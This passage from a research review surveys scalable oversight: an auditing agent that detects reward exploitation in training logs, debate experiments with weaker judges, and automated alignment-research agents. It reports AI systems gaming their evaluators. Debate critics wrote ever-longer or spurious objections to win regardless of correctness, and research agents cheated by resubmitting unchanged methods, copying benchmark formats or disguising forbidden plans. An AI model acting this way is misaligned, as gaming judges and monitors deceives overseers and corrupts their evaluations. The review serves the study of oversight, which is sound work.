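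Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent to find when exploitation began, using the training logs. The agent had access to prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate clean and bonus scores. It compared answers from different stages of training, produced a hypothesis about what was changing, and searched for the step where the change began. The better version detected exploitation in all six affected runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined a fixed set of samples one at a time missed exploitation in three of the six runs.

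But the researchers tested the agent only on runs in which exploitation had occurred, so its rate of false alarms on healthy runs is unknown. It also did not always identify the bias correctly. In the run with warm closings, for instance, it blamed padding in the form of comments about the answer. The agent, the learner and the judges all ran on Qwen models, so the agent may share some of the others' blind spots. Comparing early and late answers should reduce that problem, because an auditor can notice a habit spreading without first recognising it as bad.

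### Debate as a check by opposition

Where no answer key or test exists, a judge may do better if another model argues against the answer. Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called *debate*, in 2018. Debate still depends on the judge's opinion, but it gives the opposing model an incentive to point out problems that the first model might leave out.

Early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones, and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in this and similar experiments, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That condition handicaps consultancy, because a model would not normally argue for an answer it thinks is wrong. When the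 judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison fairer by having the stronger model defend its own answer to a programming or logic problem and letting a critic agree or disagree. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points. The judges in these pairings accepted fewer wrong answers (false-positive rates fell by 7 to 10 percentage points) and rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

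In the pairings where debate worked, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without verifying it. It is hard to say which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and the two conditions were always present or absent together. Further rounds of argument did not help.

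A judge's existing beliefs also matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known scientific and technological questions. By design, about half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser did not improve it. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

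Results with AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When judges of the same kind discussed a question, those in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted it.

None of these experiments trained the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played two roles, writing solutions and criticising them. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured it, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25, so each role gained what the other lost.

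Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and held through many further steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. Slower learning may partly explain why accuracy held for longer, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and gave only half of each batch to writing solutions, but it would not explain the higher peak.

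The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words fixed this but prevented the critic from making more complicated points. Kenton and colleagues also describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which the author's accuracy rose but the critic still exploited the judge with spurious objections. Debate therefore reduces the judge's errors only while being right is the easiest way for either side to win, and here a fixed word limit was needed to ensure that.

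### Measurable and unmeasurable research goals

The difference between checking results and asking for an opinion matters especially when AI agents do research on AI safety. Some parts of *alignment research*, which aims to make models behave as intended, have clear measures of success.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents devised training methods for open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

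$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

For example, raising a model from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks. That mean is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement, so a trick that worked on only one benchmark scored zero.

The experimenters kept one more benchmark entirely out of the agents' reach. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. But the experimenters also used that benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so they ran a final test that they had not used to select anything. For this they used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods beat the untrained model on this test in almost every case.

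For seven of the failures, a total of 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had also submitted ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, on average after about six hours of work. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of roughly 150 attempts, so its score was partly due to luck.

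Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Other agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The monitor that confirmed these cases was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the true rate may be higher.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After training, that version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker evidence than the main experiment's because this time the agents were optimising for the Petri score.

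Choosing which research to do has no such measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs with strong confidence and scores that differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, give or take about ten points, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

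Unlike the models, the researchers had the benefit of discussion. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. But there are other signs of the same weakness. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with papers people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge that responds to presentation would miss most of that difference.

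*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such judgments can't be avoided. Nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to see whether it causes harm, so someone has to judge what the available tests imply. Training agents on human approval would leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss, and agents with the same weights and training data would tend to make the same errors.

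Whether studies share the same errors matters most when someone combines their results. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If their errors would all come from the same mistaken assumption, the chance is still one in ten.
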